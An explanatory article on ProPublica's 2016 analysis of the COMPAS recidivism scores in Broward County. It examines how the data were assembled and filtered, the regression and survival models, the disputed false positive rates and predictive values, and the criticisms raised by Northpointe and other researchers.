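# How ProPublica Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Scores, and the Data It Released

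## What counted as recidivism, and how the records were assembled

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores people in the criminal justice system on their risk of new offenses. Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, first developed it in 1998. Courts, jails and probation agencies across the United States use the scores when deciding whom to release and how closely to supervise them. On 23 May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of the tool, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which argued that the scores were biased against black defendants. The same four reporters, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu, Lauren Kirchner and Julia Angwin, explained their methods in a technical companion published the same day, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

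Larson, then ProPublica's data editor, is listed first in the companion's byline and was largely responsible for the statistics. He said in the Data Stories podcast episode *Machine Bias with Jeff Larson* that he had expected the tool to be good at separating people who would reoffend from people who would not. Angwin recalled in ProPublica's *How We Decided to Test Racial Bias in Algorithms* that when the violent-crime predictions turned out to be right only about 20 percent of the time, she had him recalculate the figure four times and then ran the numbers herself.

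The reporters asked how accurately COMPAS predicts recidivism, meaning a return to crime, and whether it errs differently for black and white defendants. Little research existed on either question. ProPublica cited a 2013 review of 19 risk tools used in the United States. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, who conducted the review, found only one or two American validation studies for most of the tools, often by the tool's developers. Desmarais told the reporters she could find no substantial set of studies on racial bias.

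### The score and the county

A COMPAS score ranks a person against other offenders on a whole-number scale from 1 to 10. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the software compares the person's raw result with those of a norm group, a reference population of offenders that the customer agency selects, and reports which tenth of that group the person falls into. If someone scores 4, 60 percent of the norm group looks riskier and 30 percent looks less risky. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The score is not a probability of arrest, and the same person could get a different score with a different norm group.

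Broward County, Florida, which includes Fort Lauderdale, began using COMPAS in May 2008. Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) described how staff used it in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, a Florida State University study for the county sheriff. Staff interviewed arrested people in the main jail for about twenty minutes, usually before their first court appearance, and took roughly half of the information from official records. The software then scored each person's risk of recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. Staff did not cover the three satellite booking sites, and they skipped people who refused the interview or who seemed likely to post a low bond within hours. Any sample of scored Broward defendants is therefore a selected group of the people arrested there, at least if staff still worked this way a few years later.

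Blomberg and colleagues found it difficult to determine how much the scores mattered to the judge. He told ProPublica's reporters only that he took the score under consideration. The county's public defenders told Angwin that they had never heard of the scores.

ProPublica chose Broward because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in decisions about release before trial, and because Florida has a strong open-records law. The law was a major reason. Larson and Angwin had both tried to investigate pricing algorithms at airlines or online stores, but Larson said in the Data Stories interview that they could not get enough information, because companies, unlike a sheriff's office, don't have to answer public records requests. The county first quoted $11,000 for the scores, then lowered the price to $1,000 after ProPublica brought in a lawyer.

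### Joining the records

The sheriff's office provided the scores but no criminal histories, so the reporters had to compile those themselves to learn what each person did after being scored. They downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, through 1 April 2016, from the Broward County Clerk's website. They added jail records from the sheriff for January 2013 to April 2016 and incarceration records from the Florida Department of Corrections to determine when each person was free and could be arrested again.

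No common identifier linked these sources. Larson asked the county for a booking number that would connect a score to a case and learned that the county's own staff matched records by name and date of birth. ProPublica also matched on first name, last name and date of birth, and described this as the technique used in the Florida State study. Blomberg and colleagues used a slightly different procedure in that study, accepting a match on first and last name, or on last name and date of birth, provided that the COMPAS assessment fell within 31 days of the jail booking.

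Names and birth dates contain typing errors, and a wrong match can attach a stranger's arrest to a defendant who had no new arrest, or hide an arrest that did happen. To measure the problem, the reporters checked 400 randomly chosen cases and found errors in 15, a rate of 3.75 percent with a margin of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. In the Data Stories interview, Larson described months of such hand-checking. He had read about 2,000 cases himself, and thought that Angwin and Kirchner had probably read more.

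An error rate of that size is tolerable for this analysis. In a sample of 7,000 people, it would mean about 260 bad matches, enough to make the estimates slightly less accurate but far too few to produce the gap of more than 20 points between black and white defendants' false positive rates. ProPublica did not report whether mismatches were more common for one race than for another, and 15 errors would be too few to tell.

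The clerk's records cover Broward County, so an arrest elsewhere could easily be missing. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, an economist's re-examination of the files, Barenstein (2019) raised the concern that people who died during the follow-up or moved away from Florida would look law-abiding in the data. Barenstein also counted 688 people with more than one COMPAS screening date, for whom ProPublica had evidently picked one.

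### What counted as a new offense

ProPublica based its definition of recidivism on Northpointe's. In a 2009 validation study, the company had defined recidivism as an arrest that involves fingerprinting, a charge and a filing under one of the FBI's standard crime codes. ProPublica interpreted this as a criminal offense that led to a jail booking and took place after the crime for which the person received the COMPAS score.

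To apply the definition, the reporters first looked for a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the COMPAS screening and treated it as the scored offense. Anything later could count as recidivism except traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for failing to appear at a hearing, and new charges for something the person had done before the screening.

For most of the analysis, ProPublica defined *two-year recidivism* as a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years of the COMPAS screening. It chose two years because Northpointe's practitioners guide gives that as the period over which the score is meant to predict recidivism. A U.S. Sentencing Commission study of 25,000 federal prisoners also supported the choice, finding that most of those who reoffended did so within two years of release.

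For violent recidivism, the reporters used the FBI's definition of violent crime, which covers murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. The Florida State team had used a broader definition, which covered any charge whose description indicated harm or a threat of bodily injury to someone, and included ordinary assault and battery. The choice of definition affects how accurate a violence score appears, because under a broader definition more of the people the score flags count as correct predictions.

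Deputies book Paul Keller, an invented defendant, into the Broward jail on 10 March 2013 for felony theft. Pretrial staff screen him the next day, and he scores 6, a medium score, which ProPublica grouped with the high scores as "higher risk". The theft charge is dated 12 March, within the 30-day window, so the theft becomes his scored offense. He leaves jail on 13 March.

In July Keller gets a speeding ticket. In September he misses a hearing, and deputies arrest him for it and release him the same day. In January 2014 prosecutors charge him with a burglary from December 2012. None of this makes him a recidivist, because the first event is a traffic matter, the second is a failure to appear, and the burglary predates his screening. On 5 November 2014, police book him into jail for shoplifting, a new misdemeanor just under twenty months after the screening. This makes him a two-year recidivist,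 though not a violent one, and ProPublica counts his score of 6 as a correct prediction in its error tables.

If Keller's shoplifting arrest had come in May 2015, about 26 months after the screening, the two-year measure would have counted him as not reoffending and his score of 6 as a false positive. Barenstein found 220 people in that position in ProPublica's two-year data. If Keller had stolen from the shop without getting caught, he would also have been a false positive. ProPublica measured arrests, which depend on where the police are looking as well as on what people do. Larson made a related point in the Data Stories interview about the questionnaire, in which defendants have to state how many people they know who have been arrested. He said the answer will differ in neighborhoods with a history of heavy policing.

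### From 18,610 people to 6,172

The county gave ProPublica data on all 18,610 people who received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. ProPublica discarded the scores from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial.

Two further cuts followed, and the published methodology gives a reason for only one. Barenstein found that the last 756 person IDs, numbers 11002 to 11757, were missing from the files ProPublica built for its analysis, and he could find no explanation. The IDs do not run in date order, and many of these people had been screened early enough for a full two-year follow-up. ProPublica also removed people for whom it could find no case to go with the score. There were 719, but 49 were already among the missing 756, so this cut removed another 670 and left 10,331 people.

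From there the analysis splits in two. A Cox regression, a method that compares how quickly groups reach an event, can use people with any length of follow-up, and ProPublica ran it on 10,314 defendants. The error tables need a yes or no after two years. On average the defendants had spent only 623 days out of custody by the time data collection stopped, well short of two years, and so this requirement was costly. ProPublica kept people who had either been arrested again within two years or spent at least two years outside jail and prison, 7,214 in all. (Barenstein showed that this rule let in too many of the first kind.)

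The logistic regression, which estimates how race and other factors relate to a higher score, used 6,172 of those 7,214 people. It includes the seriousness of the charge, so it requires reliable data on the scored offense. ProPublica's released code lists the conditions for inclusion, and Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a Python library for fairness analysis, repeats them. If the dates for the scored offense were more than 30 days apart, ProPublica assumed that it had the wrong offense and dropped the person. It also dropped ordinary traffic offenses, of which there were only two.

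| Stage | People | Released file | What ProPublica did |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores from 2013 and 2014 | 18,610 | compas-scores-raw.csv | Obtained them from the sheriff's office |
| Scored before trial | 11,757 | compas-scores.csv | Discarded parole, probation and other stages |
| Usable pretrial records | 10,331 | cox-parsed.csv | Dropped 756 IDs without explanation, then 670 more people with no matching case |
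| Survival sample (Cox regression) | 10,314 | cox-parsed.csv | Kept follow-up of any length |
| Error-table sample | 7,214 | compas-scores-two-years.csv | Required a new arrest within two years, or two years out of custody |
| Regression sample (logistic regression) | 6,172 | compas-scores-two-years.csv, after filtering | Required reliable dates for the scored offense |

These figures are for general recidivism. The violent-recidivism analyses used different samples, with 10,985 people in the Cox regression, 6,454 in the error tables and 4,020 in the logistic regression. ProPublica's public repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, contains all the files, along with the code and a database, compas.db, of criminal histories, jail and prison terms, and scores.

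Most people remember the number 7,000 because Angwin and colleagues used it in the main article. It corresponds to the sample used for the error tables, not the number of scores the county released. Several decisions reduced the original 18,610 people to that sample, which is less than two-fifths as large.

The published counts allow a check on whether the last of those decisions skewed the results. Between the error-table sample and the regression sample, ProPublica lost 521 of 3,696 black defendants and 351 of 2,454 white defendants, which is 14 percent of each group. The share of people arrested again rose only from 45.1 to 45.5 percent. The effect of the missing 756 is harder to judge, since nobody has established why they are missing.

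### Were pretrial defendants the right people to study?

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp raised this objection first among five in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in *Federal Probation*. They wrote that Northpointe had developed the COMPAS recidivism scales on and for people under supervision after their cases had ended. ProPublica discarded the scores it had for probationers and parolees and tested the scales on defendants who had not yet been convicted. Pretrial tools usually predict other outcomes, chiefly failure to appear, and ProPublica had excluded arrests for failure to appear from its definition of recidivism.

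They were right about the origin of the scales. Northpointe said in answers to customers' questions that it developed the general recidivism scale on presentence and probation intake cases. Its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* gives the example of a pretrial office that uses only the failure-to-appear scales and leaves the recidivism and violence scales to probation officers. But the guide also describes the core assessment as suitable for people at any point during their supervision.

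In a related complaint, Northpointe questioned whether the people in the sample were pretrial defendants at all. ProPublica replied that the county's data record each person's legal status at the time of scoring, and that it had kept the pretrial scores because pretrial release is the main use of the score in Broward. Six years earlier, Blomberg and colleagues at Florida State had also tested the recidivism score on Broward defendants released before trial, because they knew of no study that had validated COMPAS for that purpose.

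The reply is sound for the question ProPublica asked about Broward. If a county gives judges a recidivism score at bail hearings, the score should be tested on the people at those hearings, whatever its manufacturer intended. Flores and colleagues declined to address the county's practice. Their objection is stronger against conclusions about COMPAS in general, because a scale could do worse on pretrial defendants than on the probationers it was built for.

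A judge at a first appearance wants to know whether the defendant will come back to court and stay out of trouble until trial, and a two-year window can run long past the trial. Larson said in the Data Stories interview that Broward used COMPAS to estimate "how much of a flight risk you are", but ProPublica did not analyze the separate COMPAS score for flight risk, which the county supplied for every pretrial defendant in the sample.

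## Higher scores for comparable defendants: the logistic and Cox regressions

According to the counts in Responsibly's worked example, 57.6 percent of black defendants in the regression sample scored higher risk, compared with 33.1 percent of white defendants. The two groups also differed in age and criminal history, which both affect the score, so this gap alone does not establish bias. ProPublica therefore used logistic regression to compare defendants who were alike in those respects.

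Logistic regression estimates how each of several characteristics relates to a yes-or-no outcome when the others are held constant. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20 percent chance equals odds of 0.25. Each characteristic has a coefficient, and the sum of the coefficients that apply to a person is the natural logarithm of that person's estimated odds. Because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, each characteristic multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, its odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means the characteristic makes no difference.

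The outcome in ProPublica's model was a higher-risk score. The predictors were race, age group, sex, number of prior offenses, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor, and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica published the coefficients below, and the odds ratios are calculated from them.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with white) | 0.477 | 1.61 |
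| Hispanic (compared with white) | −0.428 | 0.65 |
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | 1.308 | 3.70 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 | 0.26 |
| Female | 0.221 | 1.25 |
| Each prior offense | 0.269 | 1.31 |
| Misdemeanor charge | −0.311 | 0.73 |
| New arrest within two years | 0.686 | 1.99 |
| Constant | −1.526 | |

Age is the strongest predictor of a higher score. The coefficient for black defendants is about as large as that for 1.8 additional prior offenses, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Berkeley D-Lab reran the model in *Chapter 2 Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, where the coefficient's 95 percent confidence interval corresponds to odds ratios between 1.41 and 1.85.

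### Where the 45 percent comes from

ProPublica summarized the race coefficient by writing that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. The coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.61, and converting that ratio into a percentage increase in probability requires knowing how likely a higher score was to begin with.

The logistic regression's constant, −1.526, is the log odds of a higher-risk score for a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offenses and has no new arrest within two years. That equals odds of 0.217, or a 17.9 percent chance. For a black man with the same profile, the log odds are −1.526 + 0.477 = −1.049, or a 25.9 percent chance. The black man is therefore 45 percent more likely to get a higher-risk score (25.9 / 17.9 = 1.45).

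Berkeley D-Lab got the same result, 1.4528, by dividing the odds ratio by (1 − p + p × odds ratio), where p is the reference defendant's chance of a higher score. Larson applied a formula of this form to a later version of the model, in a script he posted on GitHub as thejefflarson (2018). ProPublica used the same conversion to conclude that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a higher score, and that women were 19.4 percent more likely than men to get one.

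The 45 percent figure therefore applies to one kind of defendant. The next table uses ProPublica's published coefficients to calculate figures for other men with a felony charge and no new arrest. ProPublica did not report these figures itself.

| Age and record | Chance if white | Chance if black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 45, no priors | 5.3% | 8.3% | 1.56 |
| 25 to 45, no priors | 17.9% | 25.9% | 1.45 |
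| Under 25, no priors | 44.6% | 56.4% | 1.27 |
| 25 to 45, five priors | 45.5% | 57.3% | 1.26 |
| 25 to 45, ten priors | 76.2% | 83.8% | 1.10 |

The ratio shrinks as the starting chance rises, since no chance can exceed 100 percent. The gap in percentage points is wider for the man with five priors (12 points) than for the man with none (8 points). If p in the formula is 33.1 percent, the share of all white defendants in the sample who scored higher risk, black defendants are 34 percent more likely to get a higher score.

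Northpointe alleged that ProPublica had miscalculated and misinterpreted these ratios. The arithmetic is correct for the reference defendant. But in its reply to the company, ProPublica repeated the 45 percent figure as a fact about black defendants in general, which the model doesn't support. Reporting the odds ratio of 1.61 would have been safer, because in this model it is the same for everyone.

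The result for the violent-recidivism score has the same limitation. ProPublica's model gives an odds ratio of 1.93 for black defendants. Higher scores were rarer here. The white reference defendant had a 9.6 percent chance of receiving one, and his black counterpart had a 17.0 percent chance. ProPublica's figure of 77 percent is the relative difference between these two chances.

### The reverse-regression objection

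ProPublica's model predicts scores partly from later arrests, whereas a regression in a validation study usually predicts arrests from scores. Northpointe called ProPublica's version a reverse regression that relied on a badly measured predictor. Flores and colleagues also found it odd, pointing out that the score comes before the arrest, so ProPublica seemed to have confused its dependent and independent variables.

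ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was related to getting a high score after controlling for other factors, including later recidivism, and was not trying to predict who would reoffend. That answers the point about timing, because a researcher can look back at people with the same outcome and ask how they had scored.

The measurement problem is more serious. ProPublica also told Northpointe that the regression accounted for the two groups' different rates of recidivism, but controlling for later arrest does this only partly. Suppose a score is exactly right, so that everyone in one group has a 50 percent chance of arrest and scores 50, while everyone in another has a 30 percent chance and scores 30. Among people with no new arrest, the scores are still 50 and 30, so a regression that holds the outcome constant finds the full 20-point gap even though the score has treated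 nobody unfairly.

Whether a person gets arrested depends partly on luck, so the outcome is a noisy measure of the risk that the score is meant to capture. Age, prior offenses and the other controls in ProPublica's model account for some of the remaining difference in risk, but the coefficient for race can reflect whatever they miss.

### Missing inputs and crude ages

Race is not among the documented inputs to the COMPAS formula, so the coefficient must reflect something else that differs between black and white defendants. Northpointe noted that ProPublica's data lacked most of the inputs. The general recidivism score draws on age and three subscales. Using ProPublica's files and further court records, Rudin, Wang and Coker could compute all 4 items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse (*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism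 Prediction*, 2020).

One question on the COMPAS form asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above minimum wage. If black defendants in Broward reported more difficulty than white defendants with the same age and record, their answers would raise their scores, and the increase would appear as an effect of race in a regression that left those answers out.

This would explain how the disparity arises but would not make it harmless, because a defendant with poor job prospects would still get a higher score. Whether that score is misleading depends on whether people who give such answers are arrested again more often.

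Rudin and colleagues also criticized how ProPublica handled age. ProPublica divided defendants into three age groups, which treated everyone from 25 to 45 alike. Rudin and colleagues estimated that the raw score falls steadily within that range, by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33 and 0.033 points a year after that. If the black defendants in an age group are younger on average than the white defendants, some of the effect of their youth will look like an effect of race.

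They reproduced a large race coefficient with ProPublica's method, then subtracted their own estimate of the age effect from the raw scores and tried to predict what was left. Adding race to the available criminal-history items reduced the typical error of their linear model only from 0.573 to 0.562 points. From this they hypothesized that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

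The criticism of the age groups is convincing, but this last test is a weak way to answer ProPublica's question. Two groups can differ on average even when individuals within each vary so much that knowing someone's group hardly improves a prediction. The published race coefficient is probably too large, but the test does not show that it would disappear.

### Turning the regression around

Flores and colleagues fitted the regression in the usual direction, predicting a new arrest within two years for the 5,278 black and white defendants in the regression sample. They added the predictors in stages.

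| Predictors | Odds ratio for black defendants |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, race | 1.45 (significant) |
| Age, sex, race, decile score | 1.09 (not significant) |
| The same, plus race × decile score | 1.12 (not significant) |

With only age and sex held constant, black defendants had 45 percent higher odds of a new arrest than white defendants. This figure matches ProPublica's only by coincidence. Once the decile score is in the model, race adds almost nothing to the prediction. Each additional point of score multiplies the odds of a new arrest by 1.30. The interaction term, which measures whether that multiplier differs by race, is 0.99, so a point raises the odds by nearly the same factor for black and white defendants. Flores and colleagues concluded that a given score corresponds to roughly the same likelihood of recidivism regardless of race.

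ProPublica compared the scores of people with the same record and the same later outcome, while Flores and colleagues compared the rates of new arrest among people with the same score. The two results are compatible. The imaginary score in the earlier example would pass Flores and colleagues' test perfectly, because everyone who scores 50 has a 50 percent chance of arrest, but it would still produce a racial gap in ProPublica's regression.

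The second comparison is better for deciding whether the score exaggerates black defendants' risk of arrest. Black defendants had slightly more new arrests than white defendants with the same score. They should have had fewer if questions about jobs or drugs had raised their scores without a matching difference in risk.

In ProPublica's regression, women got higher scores than comparable men. Flores and colleagues found a consistent result but did not pursue it. In their regression, women's odds of a new arrest were 0.61 times those of men of the same age with the same score, a significant difference. ProPublica also estimated that 47.5 percent of women with high scores reoffended within two years, against 61.2 percent of men with high scores. By the standard that Flores and colleagues used to clear the score of racial bias, the score overstates women's risk. Northpointe offers a separate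 version for women, which Broward did not use.

### The Cox model

ProPublica's Cox model also uses the timing of arrests. It estimates the hazard, which is the rate at which people who are free and have not yet been rearrested get arrested at a given point after screening. Each time someone is rearrested, the model compares that person's score category with those of everyone else still at risk after the same number of days. The result is a hazard ratio, which the model assumes is constant throughout the follow-up.

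In the Cox model, people were at risk from the day of their screening until a new offense or 1 April 2016, whichever came first, except while they were in custody. Paul Keller, the invented defendant, left jail two days after his screening, so he enters the comparison on day 2 and leaves it on day 604, when he is arrested for shoplifting. If that arrest had come in May 2015, it would have been too late for the two-year measure but would still have counted in the Cox model.

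The 10,314 defendants in the survival sample take up 13,344 rows, each with a start and an end, because time in custody interrupts some people's records. Berkeley D-Lab's *Chapter 4 Bias in the algorithm* reran the analysis without 32 further rows that had impossible dates because of errors in the jail records.

ProPublica found a hazard ratio of 3.5 for high scores compared with low ones, and the coefficient for medium scores implies a ratio of 2.2. Northpointe's validation study had reported 5.6 for high scores. The scores therefore predicted new arrests in Broward, but less strongly than in the company's study.

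Concordance measures how well the score ranks people by risk. The three categories ranked 63.6 percent of comparable pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The full 1-to-10 scale raises this to 66.4 percent because it separates many people who share a category. Northpointe had reported 68 percent and cited a rule of thumb that values between 60 and 70 percent indicate low to moderate accuracy.

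Concordance was almost equal by race, at 62.5 percent for white defendants and 62.3 percent for black defendants. Each figure measures how well the score ranks people within one race, so equal figures don't rule out bias between races. If someone added a point to every black defendant's score, their order and the concordance would stay the same, but the score would be biased against them. Flores and colleagues found a similar balance with a related measure on the regression sample (0.69 and 0.70). They wrote that this contradicted ProPublica's conclusions, but it doesn't, because their figures also describe ranking within each race.

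### One interaction, two readings

ProPublica fitted a second Cox model with an interaction between race and score category to test whether a high score means the same thing for both races. High-scoring white defendants had 3.61 times the hazard of low-scoring white defendants, while the ratio for black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score was "performing differently among racial subgroups".

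Those ratios have different denominators. The same published coefficients allow a comparison of every group with low-scoring white defendants:

| Score category | White defendants | Black defendants | Black relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Medium | 2.32 | 2.58 | 1.11 |
| High | 3.61 | 3.95 | 1.09 |

Northpointe compared black and white defendants at the same score level and found that black defendants had a higher hazard in every score category, so the score did not overstate their risk relative to white defendants. The ratio of the high-score hazard to the low-score hazard is smaller for black defendants (2.99) than for white defendants (3.61) because low-scoring black defendants had a hazard a third higher than low-scoring white defendants, which makes the denominator larger.

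The interaction also depends on measuring differences as ratios. Moving from a low to a high score adds 2.61 units of hazard for white defendants and 2.63 for black defendants, where one unit is the hazard of a low-scoring white defendant. The increases are practically identical on this additive scale. ProPublica's result is a fair description of the ratios, but it is poor evidence of bias against black defendants.

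It is also statistically uncertain. The p-value for the high-score interaction is 0.0574, so if there were no real difference, chance would produce an interaction at least this large in about 6 of every 100 samples. ProPublica called this "almost statistically significant" and still drew its conclusion. Flores and colleagues quoted the p-value of 0.0578 for medium scores, accused the reporters of torturing the data, and proposed a threshold of 0.001 for a sample of this size.

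Their alternative suggestion, to look at the size of the effect and its confidence interval, is more useful. Based on the published standard error, the true high-to-low ratio for black defendants could be anywhere from 32 percent smaller to 1 percent larger than the ratio for white defendants. That range is too wide for a firm conclusion in either direction. ProPublica reported no significant interaction for the violent score.

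Northpointe also found that some people's time intervals in the survival data overlapped, so the model counted them twice for the same days. ProPublica conceded the mistake and expressed regret, but found only four such people among the 10,985 in the violent-recidivism data. It said that removing them would not change the results, which is easy to believe with so few cases.

ProPublica's more substantial answer was another Cox model. In its technical reply, included in its *July 2016 Archive* (2016), ProPublica objected that Northpointe had compared the races without correcting for age, sex and prior crimes. It reported that, after this correction, black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants. Larson cited the model again the next month in a comment on an analysis that abegong (2016) had posted on GitHub, and wrote that it "confirms our findings".

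This result is compatible with that of Flores and colleagues, who did not hold prior offenses constant. Suppose that COMPAS gives too little weight to criminal history and too much to answers about work or drugs. If black defendants have longer records and also give more of the answers that raise the score, the first error makes their scores too low and the second makes them too high. The errors could cancel out on average, which would produce the result Flores and colleagues found, but comparing people with equal records would reveal the second error. Rudin and colleagues did find that the general score depends only weakly on criminal history. Testing the explanation properly would require the questionnaire answers.

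## Unequal error rates: the tables and the dispute over them

ProPublica's best-known finding needs no regression. The reporters took the 7,214 people in the error-table sample, sorted them by score and by whether they had a new arrest within two years, and counted. ProPublica published these counts for black and white defendants:

| | Low score | Higher-risk score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
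| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Almost every figure in the dispute is a ratio of these counts, and the ratios have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had scored higher risk. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had scored low. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a higher-risk score who went on to have a new arrest.

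| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 44.85% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 27.99% | 461 / 966 = 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 62.97% | 505 / 854 = 59.13% |
| Base rate | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.43% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.36% |

Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored higher risk. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely as black defendants to have been scored low risk. But black and white defendants with higher-risk scores were arrested again at about the same rate.

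These ratios are easy to confuse, and ProPublica sometimes confused them. In its July 2016 reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45 percent of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, against 23 percent of comparably scored white defendants. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, the share with no new arrest was actually lower for black defendants (37 percent) than for white defendants (41 percent). That December, Angwin and Larson made the same kind of mistake about low scores in a follow-up for ProPublica, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. They wrote that white defendants labeled low risk were far more likely to face new charges than black defendants with comparable scores. In the table, 29 percent of low-scoring white defendants had a new arrest, compared with 35 percent of low-scoring black defendants.

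ProPublica also wrote in its methodology that the score "correctly predicted an offender's recidivism 61 percent of the time". That figure is the positive predictive value for the whole sample (2,035 of 3,317 people with higher-risk scores). Overall accuracy, which also counts correct low scores, is 65.4 percent (4,716 of 7,214). The main article correctly described the 61 percent as a share of the people deemed likely to reoffend, but compared it to a coin flip. Flagging people by coin flip would have had a positive predictive value of 45 percent, because 45 percent of the whole sample had a new arrest.

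The violent-recidivism score showed the same pattern. False positive rates were 38 percent for black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, false negative rates were 38 and 63 percent, and positive predictive values were 21 and 17 percent. The predictive values are low partly because only 11 percent of that sample had a violent arrest.

### Northpointe's case for predictive values

Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. Their central argument was that a judge can't use the false positive rate, because it describes people who turned out to have no new arrest, and nobody can identify those people at a bail hearing. They said a judge can instead use the positive predictive value, which is the chance of a new arrest for someone with a higher-risk score. That value was similar for both races, a property called predictive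 parity.

The parity is approximate. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) found a statistically significant disparity in predictive value between black and white defendants. A conventional comparison of the two proportions in the table puts the gap at 3.8 percentage points, plus or minus 3.9, which is borderline. In either case the gap is small, and a higher-risk score overstated white defendants' risk slightly more. (Both values are somewhat too high because of a sampling error in the two-year file.)

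Northpointe's other main evidence was the ROC curve. For every possible cutoff score, the curve plots the true positive rate, which is the share of people arrested again whom the cutoff would flag, against the false positive rate. The area under the curve is a measure of ranking much like concordance. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting half. Northpointe put the area at about 0.69 for both races.

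ProPublica objected that Northpointe had smoothed the curves even though the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and that the smoothing hid differences between the groups. But identical curves, like equal concordance, would not have settled the dispute, because a cutoff of 5 falls at a different point on the curve for each group. That cutoff correctly flags 72 percent of black defendants who were arrested again and wrongly flags 45 percent of those who were not. For white defendants, the figures are 52 and 23 percent.

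Northpointe also objected to the error table in *Machine Bias*. The row "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" gave 44.9 percent for black defendants and 23.5 percent for white defendants. Most people would read this as the share of those labeled higher risk who did not reoffend, which Northpointe called a "target population error". The numbers are false positive rates, the share of those who did not reoffend who were labeled higher risk, which Northpointe called "model errors". ProPublica answered that it had reported true and false positive rates, which was accurate but did not address the label. Northpointe was right about the label, because under its natural reading the correct numbers are 37 percent for black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants.

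### ProPublica's defense of error rates

ProPublica's main reply was that the people being scored have interests too. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from a defendant's. Larson made the same argument in the Data Stories interview, saying that an equally calibrated test is "great for a criminal justice agency" but that a high rating seriously affects someone trying to clean up their life. He argued that the direction of the mistakes is what matters, and that criminal justice is the social institution most deliberately designed to prevent false positives, since the law presumes innocence. He also granted that releasing someone who turns out to be dangerous has a social cost.

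This is a good reason to report false positive rates, even though judges can't identify the false positives in advance, as Northpointe points out. A county deciding whether to buy the tool can look at past cases and check who was harmed by its mistakes.

ProPublica went further and said that the score put too many black defendants in the higher-risk group. It put 59 percent of them there, but only 51 percent were arrested again. Among white defendants, it put 35 percent there, and 39 percent were arrested again. This does not show that the score exaggerated anyone's risk, because an accurate score can flag more people than are later arrested. If each of 100 people has a 60 percent chance of arrest, an accurate score with a cutoff at 50 percent flags all 100, and about 60 of them are arrested.

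Larson's exchange with abegong on GitHub in August 2016 has the same weakness. Larson argued that a user of the score will pick a threshold and treat people above it more harshly, and that medical researchers analyze prognostic models this way. He then said that the score "over predicts" black defendants' risk, citing the 805 black defendants labeled higher risk who did not reoffend. But a perfectly calibrated score would also produce false positives, because if 63 percent of the people it labels higher risk are later arrested, the other 37 percent are false positives.

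### The cut point

Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rate. Flores and colleagues wrote that the reporters had forced a yes-or-no prediction on a tool built to give probabilities in three categories. They said the standard practice is to run the analysis twice, counting the medium group as high risk in one run and low risk in the other.

ProPublica had in fact run both, though it gave the second version only a sentence in the methodology.

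| Scores counted as positive | False positive rate, black | False positive rate, white | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high (5 to 10) | 45% | 23% | 21 points | 1.9 |
| High only (8 to 10) | 16% | 5% | 11 points | about 3 |

Northpointe was right that including medium scores raises the rates, and doing so also widens the gap in percentage points. But the disparity remains when only high scores are counted, and as a ratio it is larger. ProPublica called the disparity "starker" at the higher cutoff, which is true only of the ratio.

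Merging the medium and high categories hides a difference in the rearrest rates that Flores and colleagues reported. Among defendants with medium scores, 53 percent of white and 56 percent of black defendants were arrested again, compared with 73 and 75 percent of those with high scores. A medium score therefore means roughly even odds of rearrest, and calling it a false prediction whenever no arrest follows treats it as a firmer prediction than it is. ProPublica defended its cutoff by citing Northpointe's guide, which says medium and high scores both "garner more interest from supervision agencies". If agencies do act on medium scores, that justifies the cutoff for studying the scores' consequences.

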